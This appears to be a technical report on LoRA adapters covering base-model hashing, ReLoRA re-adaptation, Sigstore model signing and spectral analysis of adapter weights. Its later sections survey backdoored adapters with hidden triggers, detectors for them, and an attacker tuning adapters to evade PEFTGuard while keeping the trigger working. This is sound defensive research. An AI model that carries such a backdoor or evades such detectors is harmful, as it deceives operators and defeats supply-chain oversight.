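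A cryptographic hash gives a more direct check. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Any change to the input gives an unrelated result. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore record the hash of each base model file at training time, and an operator can recompute the hashes and check that they match before attaching the adapter. PEFT's LoRA settings have no field for these hashes, so they have to go in a separate manifest, which can then be signed.

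A hash mismatch does not always mean that the weights differ. File hashes also change when the same weights are saved in safetensors instead of pickle format, or split into a different number of files.

Even when the base model's files have the right hashes, software can change the weights after reading them. To save memory, a loader can round the base weights to 8 or 4 bits each, a step called quantization, and then attach the same adapter. Suppose a base weight is 0.37 and the adapter adds 0.02, for a total of 0.39. If quantization rounds the base weight to 0.4, the total becomes 0.42, and the rounding error of 0.03 is larger than the adapter's contribution. An operator therefore has to record the loading precision as well as the hashes.

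Some adapters depend on how the base model's weights were rounded. Apple (2025) compressed its on-device language model to 2 bits per weight and then trained low-rank adapters to recover the lost quality. LoftQ, one of PEFT's initialisation methods, starts A and B at values that offset the rounding error. Adding the same correction to the original, unrounded weights would introduce an error.

### When the developer replaces the base

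A company that updates its base model has to decide what to do with the adapters it trained on the old one. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters at about four hours each would take 8,000 GPU-hours.

The option that takes the least compute is to attach the old adapter to the new base without any training, as PortLLM does. To test it, Xu and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They then trained the base model further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles, in that order. After each stage, the old adapter did worse than it had on the original base but better than the updated base with no adapter. It did best after the news articles, even though the base had been updated for longest by then. The researchers suggest this is because news is closer to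 the model's original training text. The length of an update is therefore a poor guide to how well an old adapter will work afterwards.

Their own method, ReLoRA, trains a new adapter but does not start from zero. It combines the old adapter with the change in the base model, which is the new base weights minus the old ones, compressed to the adapter's rank:

starting adapter = s × (compressed change in the base) + t × (old ΔW)

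A search tries 20 pairs of s and t and scores each on 512 held-out examples, using the results so far to choose the next pair. The best values were 0.1 to 0.7 for s and 1.4 to 1.9 for t, so the old adapter worked best when amplified. Training then has two stages. In the first, a penalty keeps A and B close to their starting values. In the second, the penalty drops to a tenth of its strength so the adapter can fit the task more closely.

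Setting s and t both to 1 gave 35.6% accuracy on a topic-sorting task, compared with 77.2% for the best pair. The algorithm adds the mixture to the new base, which already contains the whole change, so s = 1 would count the change twice. The 35.6% is therefore not PortLLM's score, since direct reuse would be s = 0 and t = 1.

The main comparison used six classification and question-answering tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, after an update with one instruction dataset.

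| Method | Total time, six tasks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from zero | 12,628 minutes | 88.8% |
| Start from the old adapter, then fine-tune | 6,671 minutes | 89.2% |
| ReLoRA, including the search | 5,437 minutes | 89.9% |

ReLoRA was 2.3 times as fast as retraining, but about five-sixths of the time saved came simply from starting with the old adapter. The paper's headline claim of an 8.9-fold speedup is less reliable. It is based on the time each method took to reach a target accuracy on one task, which the paper reports as 255,328 seconds, or about 4,255 minutes, for retraining from zero. But the paper also reports that the complete retraining run for that task took 2,791 minutes.

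The researchers also simulated the base updates. Full updates were too demanding for their hardware, so they produced each new base by training a rank-64 LoRA on the old one. Such a change is much easier to compress to rank 16 than a full-rank change from a real release. If a new release has a different number of layers or different matrix sizes, there may be no weight difference to compute.

Re-adaptation also makes the update harder to audit. A ReLoRA adapter starts with part of the base model's change mixed in, so its ΔW no longer isolates what the model learned from the task data. Retraining from zero avoids this but takes more compute. Both methods produce a new file that needs its own hash and tests. Rolling back after the switch requires both the old adapter and the old base weights, so an operator who deletes the old base to save space can no longer roll back.

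### Apple's on-device adapters

In 2025 Apple gave app developers access to the language model built into its operating systems, which has about three billion weights, and a toolkit for training rank-32 adapters for it. Developers had to retrain their adapters for each new version of the model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* explains that each toolkit release contains the files of one matching system model, so an app that supports several model versions needs an adapter for each. Each adapter was about 160 megabytes, too large to bundle with the app, so Apple recommended keeping the adapters on a server and having each device download the one that matched its model. If a device had no compatible adapter, the app got an error. This check is stricter than loading a base model by name, and it prevents the silent mismatch described above.

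The arrangement lasted for one generation of operating systems. In 2026 Apple rebuilt the on-device model "from the ground up". Apple says it now has two on-device models, a new one with three billion weights and one with 20 billion for its most capable devices. The larger model activates one to four billion weights at a time. The last toolkit, version 26.0.0, does not work with version 27 or later of the operating systems. When a developer asked for a new one in a forum thread titled *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was that Apple is "no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple engineer called the toolkit deprecated and pointed developers to Core AI, a framework for running local models.

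App developers who relied on adapters therefore cannot move them to the new system model, even by retraining. If they run their own model instead, they control when the base changes. Apple likewise controls when its own models change, and it still uses adapters for some photo-editing features on the image model it runs on its servers.

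## Signing adapters and recording where they came from

A hash shows whether a file has changed since the hash was recorded, but not who recorded it. An attacker who replaces an adapter on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature guards against this. The signer uses a program that combines the file's hash with a secret number, the private key, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file, and a signature that passes can only be made with the private key.

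In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, settled on a common format for signing AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any size and file type. The format is not specific to whole models, so a developer can sign a folder that holds only an adapter.

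### From hashes to a signed bundle

The open-source project Sigstore maintains a package, model-signing, that does the work with one command:

1. The program computes the SHA-256 hash of every file in the folder. It skips Git's bookkeeping files and any paths the signer tells it to ignore.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash, and hashes that list to get a single value for the whole folder.
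3. It puts the manifest into a statement, a short text in a layout from in-toto, a project for recording how software is made.
4. It signs the statement and places the statement and signature together in an envelope.
5. It adds whatever a verifier will need, such as a certificate, and saves everything as one file called a Sigstore bundle. The signature is detached, meaning that it sits in this extra file and the adapter's own files stay as they were.

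To verify the folder, the program checks the signature on the statement, hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives an example with a small IBM model, where verification succeeds on the original folder and fails after the user deletes the model's settings file.

Signing one manifest of file hashes is safer than signing each file, because separately signed files can be mixed. Suppose a developer releases two versions of an adapter with the same rank, the first with α = 16 and the second with α = 32. If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine the second version's matrices with the first version's settings. Both signatures would pass, and the update would run at half strength. With a signed manifest, the settings file would not match the hash listed for the second version,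 and verification would fail.

### A sample manifest

The signed statement for a folder with the three files that Hugging Face's library saves looks roughly like this. The angle brackets stand for 64-character hashes, and the two type identifiers are shortened.

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "support-adapter",
      "digest": { "sha256": "<hash of the list below>" } }
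  ],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": { "method": "files", "hash_type": "sha256" },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "README.md",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "<hash>" },
      { "name": "adapter_config.json",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "<hash>" },
      { "name": "adapter_model.safetensors",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "<hash>" }
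    ]
  }
}
```

The four top-level fields come from in-toto's *Statement layer specification*. The subject identifies what the statement is about, and the predicate holds the claims about it. Sigstore's documentation is inconsistent about where the list of files belongs. The README of *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) places the pairs of paths and hashes in the subject, while the API documentation describes a predicate that identifies all the model's components. The sample lists the files in the predicate, as does hsiangjenli's *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*.

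### Whose signature it is

A valid signature proves only that someone with a particular private key signed the file, so the user also needs to know whose key it is. The format lets the signer choose how to establish this. The simplest way is a bare key pair, which can work inside one company, where the developer gives users the public key through a channel they already trust.

A certificate links a public key to a name. Developers can issue one to themselves, which gives outsiders no extra assurance, or get one from a certificate authority that vouches for the link. They can also keep the private key inside a hardware device that signs files without releasing the key. These keys may stay in use for years, and a thief who copies one can sign malicious adapters until somebody notices.

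Sigstore's keyless signing uses a temporary key. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the key to that login and expires soon after the signing. An automated pipeline, such as a specific workflow in a GitHub repository, can also sign under its own identity. This suits adapters because a signature from the approved training workflow shows that the file did not come from an employee's laptop.

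To verify a keyless signature, the operator supplies the identity and login provider they expect. They must get both from somewhere other than the adapter's download page. Otherwise an attacker could sign a replacement with an ordinary Google account and list that account on the page as the right one.

#### What the public log adds

With keyless signing, Sigstore also records each signature and its certificate in a public, append-only transparency log. The bundle includes proof of this entry. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users can therefore still verify a model after its short-lived certificate has expired.

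The log also lets a company watch for signatures made in its name. If a rogue employee signs an adapter with the company's identity, the entry is visible to anyone who checks the log. The log does not prevent such signatures, and the company will notice them only if someone checks it. When Sigstore released version 1.1.1 in October 2025, it was still developing a tool to monitor the log.

An auditor can compare the log with a company's list of adapters. An entry with no matching adapter suggests that someone signed an update and left it out of the records. An adapter with no matching entry is weaker evidence of a problem, because companies that use bare keys or run a private Sigstore service leave no public entry. Neither public nor private logs show whether anyone deployed the adapter.

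### Tying an adapter to its base

The sample manifest contains no hash of the base model. It covers adapter_config.json, which names the base, so editing that name would break the signature. But the name doesn't reliably identify the base weights. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) tested a random sample of 80 public LoRA adapters, and only 7.5% passed two basic checks, one for the right base and one for an update of more than negligible size. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% had a base mismatch.

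These mismatches can substantially lower a model's accuracy. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3, yet it loaded without an error. When the researchers merged a set of adapters that included it, the model's score on a school mathematics test fell by 21.7 points. Without it and another defective adapter, the score fell by 9.2 points, and the researchers traced almost all of the difference to the adapter trained on the wrong base model.

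Their check compares the declared name with the expected one, letter by letter. It would reject an adapter whose settings give a different name for an identical copy of the base, so some of the 66% may be harmless. It would also accept an adapter trained on a different base if the developer entered the expected name by mistake. A recorded hash of the base weights would identify identical copies whatever their names, but it still relies on the developer to hash the model used in training.

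#### Where the extra records can go

Red Hat (2026) advises developers to record who trained an adapter, its base model and its training dataset, and to sign the result. The signing format can't yet store most of this information. Maruseac and colleagues described a section for custom fields as "future support coming", and planned to add details such as training-data sources and model version. In its October 2025 release, Sigstore still described storing such information as an idea for the future.

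In the signing project's GitHub issue *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that the format should stay narrow, with each further claim in its own signed statement, or attestation. New claims, such as a later security scan, could then be added without invalidating the model's original signature. This suits adapters because the base and the training data are fixed when training ends, while test results keep arriving. However, an attacker can delete a separate attestation and leave the main signature intact, so operators need a rule that rejects adapters missing any required attestation.

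Two existing kinds of attestation can record much of where an adapter came from. SLSA provenance, named after a framework for securing software supply chains, describes how a file was built. Sigstore has a separate project that generates it for models built on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, including its training datasets and any foundation model it builds on.

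Only C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* discusses LoRA by name. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is best known for Content Credentials, which are signed records of where images and videos came from. The guidance recommends that an adapter's credential list the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients, each of which can carry a hash. It says that an adapter works only with the model it was trained from, so anyone who wants to use the adapter needs the base model's entry.

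| Record | What a reviewer can do with it | Where a developer can put it now |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the base weight files | Compare the server's base with the one used in training | AI bill of materials or Content Credential |
| Reference to the training data, with a hash | Check a dataset the developer produces later against the original | AI bill of materials or Content Credential |
| Training code and settings | Repeat the training run | SLSA provenance |
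| Hash of the parent adapter, if training started from one | Trace a fault to the adapter that introduced it | Content Credential or SLSA provenance, as an input |
| Evaluation results | See which tests the developer ran | A separate in-toto statement |

An evaluation score applies to a particular adapter and base together. An attestation of the score should therefore give the hashes of both, the adapter's scale and the precision at which the software loaded the base.

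The hash of a private dataset lets a developer commit to it without publishing it, but a plain hash is useful only to someone who later sees the whole dataset. Sharif, in an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a signed Merkle root instead, which is a single hash built up in layers from the hashes of all the documents. A developer can then prove that one document was in the training set by revealing only that document and a few hashes. The same draft proposes a signed record that ties a rounded model to its full-precision original, with limits on the error in each layer. That would help with adapters that work properly only on a rounded base.

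#### A workaround for the base hash

A developer can bind an adapter to its base model today without changing the format. Before signing, they add a file to the adapter folder that lists the hashes of the base model's weight files. The manifest covers every file in the folder, so the signature covers this one too. The standard verification command doesn't compare the list with the base weights on the server, so the operator has to write a short script to do that.

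Listing the base model's weight files separately is better than using a single hash for its whole folder, because that hash changes whenever the publisher fixes a typo in the README, even though the weights are the same.

This arrangement assumes that the operator has the adapter file. In *ZKLoRA*, Roy, Potash and Villagra consider a contributor who wants to keep the adapter private until certain conditions are met, while the owner of the base model needs to confirm that the adapter works with it. They propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a fact about data without revealing the data.

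### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls itself the first major model hub to do so. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate from NVIDIA's catalogue service, then run the standard verification command. Anyone who downloads all three at the same time is relying on that service not to have been compromised, so an operator should save the certificate once and reuse it.

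NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its catalogue. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release, and a signature made at publication would cover the altered version. That signature also identifies the publisher, who may not be the developer. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue includes a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 signed by NVIDIA.

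IBM uses keyless signing for its Granite models, with a company address and its own login service. It labels the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. OpenSSF describes a model hub that checks signatures itself, displays a "signed" status and lets only authorised users sign for an organisation. It planned to generate AI bills of materials later.

CoSAI ranks signing practice in three levels. The first covers basic file integrity, the second uses signatures that link a model to the models it came from, and the third uses detailed attestations that software can check against a company's rules. NVIDIA's and IBM's published procedures are at the first level because they establish who released a set of files and that the files are intact.

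Separately signed adapters seem to be rare or non-existent. NVIDIA and IBM have released signed models, so Red Hat overstated the case when it wrote in September 2026 that nobody signs safetensors files before deployment. Still, no well-known publisher appears to offer signed adapters as a regular practice. Red Hat says the tools exist and calls the discipline of using them for adapters "the gap to close". A typical adapter is a few megabytes to a few hundred, so hashing one takes at most seconds, and computing time is not the obstacle. By comparison, NVIDIA's signed copy of Llama 3.1 is 131 gigabytes.

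### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature establishes that the files are the ones the signer signed. CoSAI states that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can train an adapter to behave badly on certain topics and sign it, and the signature will still verify. If the bad behavior is discovered, the signature gives investigators an identity to start from and lets operators stop trusting everything else from that signer. Similarly, an attestation of test results proves who claimed the score, but a user who doubts the score has to run the test again.

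If its developer had signed it, the Llama 3 adapter in the study by Aharon and colleagues would also pass verification whichever base model the operator loaded, because verification checks only the adapter's folder.

An adapter's signature stays valid after the adapter is withdrawn. If a company withdraws version 3 because it gives dangerous medical advice, an attacker who can write to the server's storage could put that version back, and it would pass the signature check. The company therefore needs a current list of approved hashes and a server that loads only adapters on that list. Valid signatures also help with rollback, because an operator who returns to version 2 after a bad update can prove that the restored file is identical to the one that ran before.

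If an operator verifies an adapter at download and loads it a week later, anyone with access to the disk has had a week to change it. CoSAI recommends checking immediately before the software reads the file into memory. That check does not establish which adapters the server holds later. The serving program vLLM can load and unload adapters while it runs, if the operator enables that feature, and Red Hat warns that an attacker could load one, use it and remove it without changing any file on disk. Checking the stored files again would not detect this.

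Closing this gap requires evidence from the running server. *AEX* (2026) describes supply-chain attestations as "offline and artifact-centric" and proposes signing each exchange between a user and a model service instead. Sharif's draft includes a record that ties a server's signing key to a specific model. With either method, the user must still trust whoever controls the signing key to report truthfully which model and adapter produced the answer.

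### Signing a merged model

An operator who merges an adapter gets a new set of weight files, and CoSAI recommends a new signature for any model derived from another. The new manifest lists the hashes of the merged files, which won't match those of the base model or the adapter, since even a tiny ΔW changes the hash of every file that contains an adapted matrix. A verifier can confirm that the merged model is intact, but must trust the signer about which base and adapter were merged.

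If the operator keeps the original files, an auditor can check the claim that a merged model came from a particular base and adapter. The auditor verifies both originals, merges them again with the same software, precision and scale, and compares the hash of the result with that of the operator's merged model. The hashes match if every step is repeated exactly. The signed record for the merged model should therefore include the merge settings and the hashes of both originals. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures whenever one model is used as input for another, which here means verifying the base and the adapter before the merge.

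Without a record of which adapters were merged into a model, withdrawing a bad adapter becomes much harder. While adapters stay separate, an operator who learns that one is harmful can search every server for its hash and detach it. A merged model contains no file with that hash. If a company has merged the adapter into a dozen models and signed only the results, all twelve signatures will still verify, but none will show that the adapter is inside.

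## What size, rank and spectrum reveal about an adapter

A LoRA file contains the whole weight difference, so a reviewer can measure the update on an ordinary processor before applying it to a model. These measurements complement signatures, which identify who released an adapter, and test runs, which show how the model responds to the prompts tested. Researchers have had mixed success using such measurements to find hidden behaviour and to predict how much general ability a model will lose.

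### Singular values from the two factors

Computing singular values directly from a 4096 by 4096 ΔW takes time, especially if the adapter changes a hundred such matrices. The low rank allows a shortcut through the QR decomposition, the same split that OLoRA uses:

1. Split B into Q₁R₁. Q₁ has the shape of B and columns of length 1 at right angles, and R₁ is r × r.
2. Split the transpose of A into Q₂R₂ in the same way.
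3. Multiply the two small matrices and the scale: M = (α/r) R₁R₂ᵀ.
4. Compute the singular values of M, which has only r × r entries.

Multiplying a vector by Q₁ or Q₂ doesn't change its length, so ΔW = Q₁MQ₂ᵀ has the same non-zero singular values as M. At rank 16, M has 256 entries. In the small example from the first section, B was the column (1, 2, 0) and A was the row (2, 0, 1). Both have length √5, so M is the single number √5 × √5 = 5, which is the singular value found there.

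Measuring A and B separately would be misleading. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 changes the size of both matrices but leaves ΔW the same. If B has the columns b and −b and the two rows of A are equal, BA is zero even when every entry of A and B is non-zero. Any measurement of the update also has to include the scale α/r.

The shortcut covers only the low-rank part of a file, not layers stored in full, and a DoRA update requires more than A and B.

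### Measures of size and shape

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of an update. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW, or equivalently of its squared singular values. The top share is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them, which gives the fraction of the total strength that lies in one direction.

Spectral entropy uses all the singular values. Divide each one by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then compute

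H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The spectral entropy H is 0 if all the adapter's strength is in one direction and ln r if r directions share it equally. The effective rank, e^H, is roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to the update.

Take two updates of rank 3 with the singular values (8, 1, 1) and (4, 3, 3):

| Measure | (8, 1, 1) | (4, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of singular values | 10 | 10 |
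| Frobenius norm | 8.12 | 5.83 |
| Top share | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.64 | 1.09 |
| Effective rank | 1.9 | 3.0 |

For (8, 1, 1) the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is H = 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.64. The other update's entropy is close to the maximum of ln 3, or 1.10. The two files could have the same size and settings, but the first update acts mostly along one direction, while the second is spread almost evenly across all three.

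Researchers use different formulas for effective rank. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) squares the singular values before computing the shares, which lowers the effective ranks in the example to 1.2 and 2.9. A reported effective rank is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

An adapter's stated rank, r, is usually a poor guide to its effective rank. *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters* (2026) audits public adapters and finds effective ranks typically far below the stated ones. It counts a direction only if its singular value would be unlikely under a chance model for that layer, because the same singular value can mean different things in layers of different sizes. Effective rank also depends on training settings. In the reinforcement-learning runs in *Structure Over Scale*, larger batches gave LoRA updates a lower effective rank at the same r. An effective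 rank of 3 in a rank-64 adapter is therefore not suspicious.

### Why a small file can have a large effect

File size limits how much information an adapter can store. At 16 bits per number, a rank-16 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix can hold at most about 2.1 million bits. But file size doesn't limit how large the numbers are, so it doesn't limit how far the update moves the model.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) show this in *The Intruder Threshold*. They trained a rank-256 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, multiplied its ΔW by different factors, and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text each time. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is undecided between at each step, so lower is better. It was 6.3 with the adapter at half strength, 7.2 at normal strength, 13.7 at double strength and 15,562 at four times normal strength. Editing α in the settings file would have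 the same effect.

An adapter with fewer parameters can also make a larger update. *Nonlinearity as Rank* (2026) presents a LoRA variant that generates its matrices from a smaller set of numbers. In one layer, an adapter of this kind with 0.98 million parameters produced an update with 11.7 times the Frobenius norm of the update from a LoRA adapter with 18.87 million. According to the paper, the size of an update also depends on scaling and the training procedure, so a larger update does not show that the smaller file holds more information.

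### Size, direction and the goal of training

An update's size reveals little about its purpose. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, built 38 rank-8 adapters for a Llama model with three billion weights. Paul trained ten on answers that human raters had preferred, and fourteen on pairs of answers with the preferences reversed, so that training rewarded the answer the raters had rejected. The raters had judged harmlessness for eight of these fourteen and helpfulness for the other six.

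Paul used AUC to measure how well a score separates two groups. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means perfect separation with the order of the groups reversed.

In a pilot with six reversed adapters, size measures scored 0.275 at telling harmlessness from helpfulness, while shape measures such as entropy and effective rank scored 1.00. Both kinds of adapter had the same size profile after the same number of training steps. Size varied with the length of training, while shape and direction varied with its goal. In the main experiment, a classifier that used size, shape and direction separated every pair of groups perfectly.

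Some of this evidence is weaker than the scores suggest. Paul trained the ordinary adapters with one algorithm and the reversed ones with another, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the algorithm. The comparison between the two reversed groups avoids this problem, but its test set had only five adapters. The classifier also failed completely on adapters that Paul had constructed by calculation instead of training, rating every one of them as healthier than every reversed adapter (an AUC of 0.00). Such a classifier can therefore be relied on only for adapters made by methods represented in its training data.

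The scores were somewhat related to behaviour. The adapters with reversed harmlessness preferences complied with an average of 26.6% of 330 harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary ones. Across the 24 adapters in the ordinary and reversed groups, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and compliance was 0.72. However, the adapters with reversed helpfulness preferences also scored as abnormal, and they complied with only 15.3%. A high score indicated that an adapter's training was out of the ordinary, but the resulting adapter was only sometimes harmful.

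### Looking for hidden triggers

An adapter can carry a hidden trigger, so that the model behaves normally until a certain word or phrase appears in the input. Ordinary testing is likely to miss the trigger because the tester doesn't know the phrase. If tampering leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights, a reviewer could detect it without knowing the phrase.

#### A detector that reads twenty numbers

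*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on this idea. It uses the four weight matrices of one attention layer, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. For each matrix, the detector computes the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the top share, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines the resulting 20 numbers into a score for the adapter.

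They repeated the experiment on three models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model they calibrated a separate detector on 400 benign and 100 tampered adapters, and tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. Each detector classified all 100 of its test adapters correctly.

The detectors had to combine the measures. The two size measures did little better than chance, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. The top share and entropy scored between 0.75 and 0.83, and kurtosis between 0.79 and 0.98, depending on the model. Tampered adapters tended to have more concentrated spectra, closer to (8, 1, 1) than to (4, 3, 3).

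The detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly, but it could still make many errors on a public repository. With no false alarms among 50 benign adapters, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean about 6,000 false alarms in a repository of 100,000 adapters. The tampered test adapters also had the same two kinds of trigger as those in the calibration set. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues drew the benign adapters from eight named datasets but did not name the data behind the tampered ones, so the detector may have detected differences in the data as well as the tampering.

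#### A single statistic that stops working

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, used a much simpler measurement and a better-controlled comparison, in which the clean and tampered adapters learned the same task, recognising malicious prompts, from almost the same data. Lelle computed the Frobenius norm of BA for each of the 196 adapted matrices, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of the results. This takes less than a second on one processor thread.

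On Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, this number separated 4 clean adapters from 30 tampered ones with an AUC of 1.000, though the lowest tampered value was only about 1% above the highest clean one. On the 7-billion-weight version, with 4 clean and 19 tampered adapters, the AUC fell to 0.65. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried reached 0.70.

The cause was random variation between training runs. Each run has a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting values of A and the order of the examples. Tampering shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the small model, but by only about a quarter of that standard deviation on the large one, so changing the seed there moved the statistic more than tampering did.

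Thresholds also failed to transfer between ranks, even on the small model. Lelle set the threshold at the highest value among the clean rank-16 adapters, 10.52 in the units of this table (hundred-thousandths):

| Rank | Clean adapters | Tampered adapters | Flagged with the rank-16 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | None |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | All the tampered ones and no clean ones |
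| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | All, including the clean ones |

A reviewer can avoid this error by reading the rank from the settings file and using a threshold calibrated for it. Lelle's formula also omits the scale α/r. If α stayed at 16 in all the runs, as the description of the experiment implies, the scale was 2 at rank 8 and ½ at rank 32. Including the scale would reverse the order, with the rank-8 adapters making the largest updates.

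The statistic that had worked on the small Qwen model scored 0.56 on the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2, while four others scored 1.000. The Llama test used three clean and three tampered adapters, so a statistic unrelated to tampering would rank the three tampered ones highest one time in 20. Because Lelle compared many statistics, a perfect score is weak evidence.

#### Probing the behaviour instead

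Lelle also tested a detector that runs the model. It puts each of about forty short phrases in front of ordinary inputs and records how often the verdict changes to "benign". An adapter is suspect if one phrase changes the verdict unusually often compared with the others, or if the average rate across phrases is too high. Thresholds set on the small Qwen model correctly classified all seven adapters tested on the larger Qwen model and all four on the Llama model. Each of those sets had only one clean adapter, so the tests are much weaker evidence about false alarms than about detection.

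The weakness of behavioural probing is that it depends on guessing something close to the trigger. When no phrase in the set resembled the trigger, the detector caught 83% to 87% of the tampered adapters on the small model, with no false alarms among the four clean ones. The weight statistic caught all the adapters the probes missed. On the seven-billion-weight model the statistic added nothing, so the reviewer would have to rely on the probes alone.

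#### Why the two studies disagree

The number of labelled examples is a more likely reason for the disagreement than model size alone, because other researchers have found the signal in larger models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used hundreds of adapters to fit weights for 20 statistics, while Lelle compared single statistics against as few as three or four clean adapters. Combining many statistics can also work when each is too weak to use alone.

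The adapters also differed. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues applied LoRA at a single late layer in their main experiment, and found the two groups much harder to separate at early layers. Lelle's adapters changed seven kinds of matrix in all 28 layers, which could spread the effect of tampering thinly. Tampering mostly enlarged the matrices outside attention, by 2% to 3% on average in the small Qwen model, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% for the attention matrices. A detector that reads only the attention matrices could miss part of this change.

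Lelle's results agree in direction with the other study's, so the two are closer than their conclusions suggest. Tampered adapters had lower spectral entropy, which indicates more concentration in a few singular directions, with AUCs of 0.81 over all matrices and 0.92 outside attention. Lelle nevertheless concluded that such concentration is not the mark of tampering, because the measures that target it most directly scored between 0.52 and 0.64.

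Even a correct measurement of size does not show which matrices cause the behaviour. In one tampered adapter, Lelle replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those of a clean adapter. The type of matrix whose replacement did most to disable the trigger was not the type that had grown most.

#### PEFTGuard and an attacker who knows the detector

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trained a small neural network on the ΔW matrices themselves, rather than on summary statistics, to tell benign from tampered adapters. On its benchmark of 13,300 adapters, detection accuracy was between 98% and 100% for most combinations of model and dataset, including Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion weights. This is the best evidence that tampering remains visible in the weights of larger models.

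The network also worked across different ranks, where Lelle's threshold had failed. ΔW has the same shape at every rank, and a network trained on rank-256 adapters scored between 96% and 100% on ranks from 8 to 2,048. But on AdaLoRA adapters, a network trained on standard LoRA had an AUC of 0.000, the same complete reversal that Paul found. When the network had seen only one kind of trigger, its accuracy on other kinds was mostly between 50% and 64%. Training on three kinds raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. A base model with different matrix dimensions needs a new network, though 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy in one test.

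Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about their detector, and leave attackers who do know as an open problem. Sun and colleagues tested that case by giving a simulated attacker the same training data and settings, so it could train a copy of the detector and adjust adapters to evade detection. Random noise never helped. At the strongest setting, adjustments aimed at the copy got every adapter past the detector, but the trigger then worked only 46% of the time, compared with almost 100% before.

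Sun and colleagues conclude that evading detection involves a considerable trade-off, but their intermediate results are less reassuring. At one setting, 65% of the adjusted adapters passed as benign, the trigger worked 79% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was unchanged. An attacker needs only one adapter that passes, so a clean result from a published detector should not be a reviewer's only reason to trust a file from an unknown source.

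### Intruder dimensions and forgetting

The measurements so far use ΔW alone. Comparing the tuned matrix W₀ + ΔW with the base weights W₀ shows how the update changes the strongest directions of the matrix the model will use. This comparison reveals the intruder dimensions mentioned in the first section. Xie and Alanwar look at the ten strongest singular directions of W₀ + ΔW and count one as an intruder if its cosine with every singular direction of W₀ is below 0.5. The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

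#### When an intruder appears

A weak update only tilts the existing directions slightly. Once its strongest direction passes a certain strength, it stands out as a new one. Xie and Alanwar calculate the threshold θ from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of W₀. For a square matrix with p singular values, their formula reduces to

θ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) = the average over all i of z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z is a number slightly larger than σ₁. Singular values close to σ₁ make the largest contributions to φ, so a matrix with many directions of nearly equal top strength has a low threshold. The formula assumes that the update points in no special direction relative to W₀.

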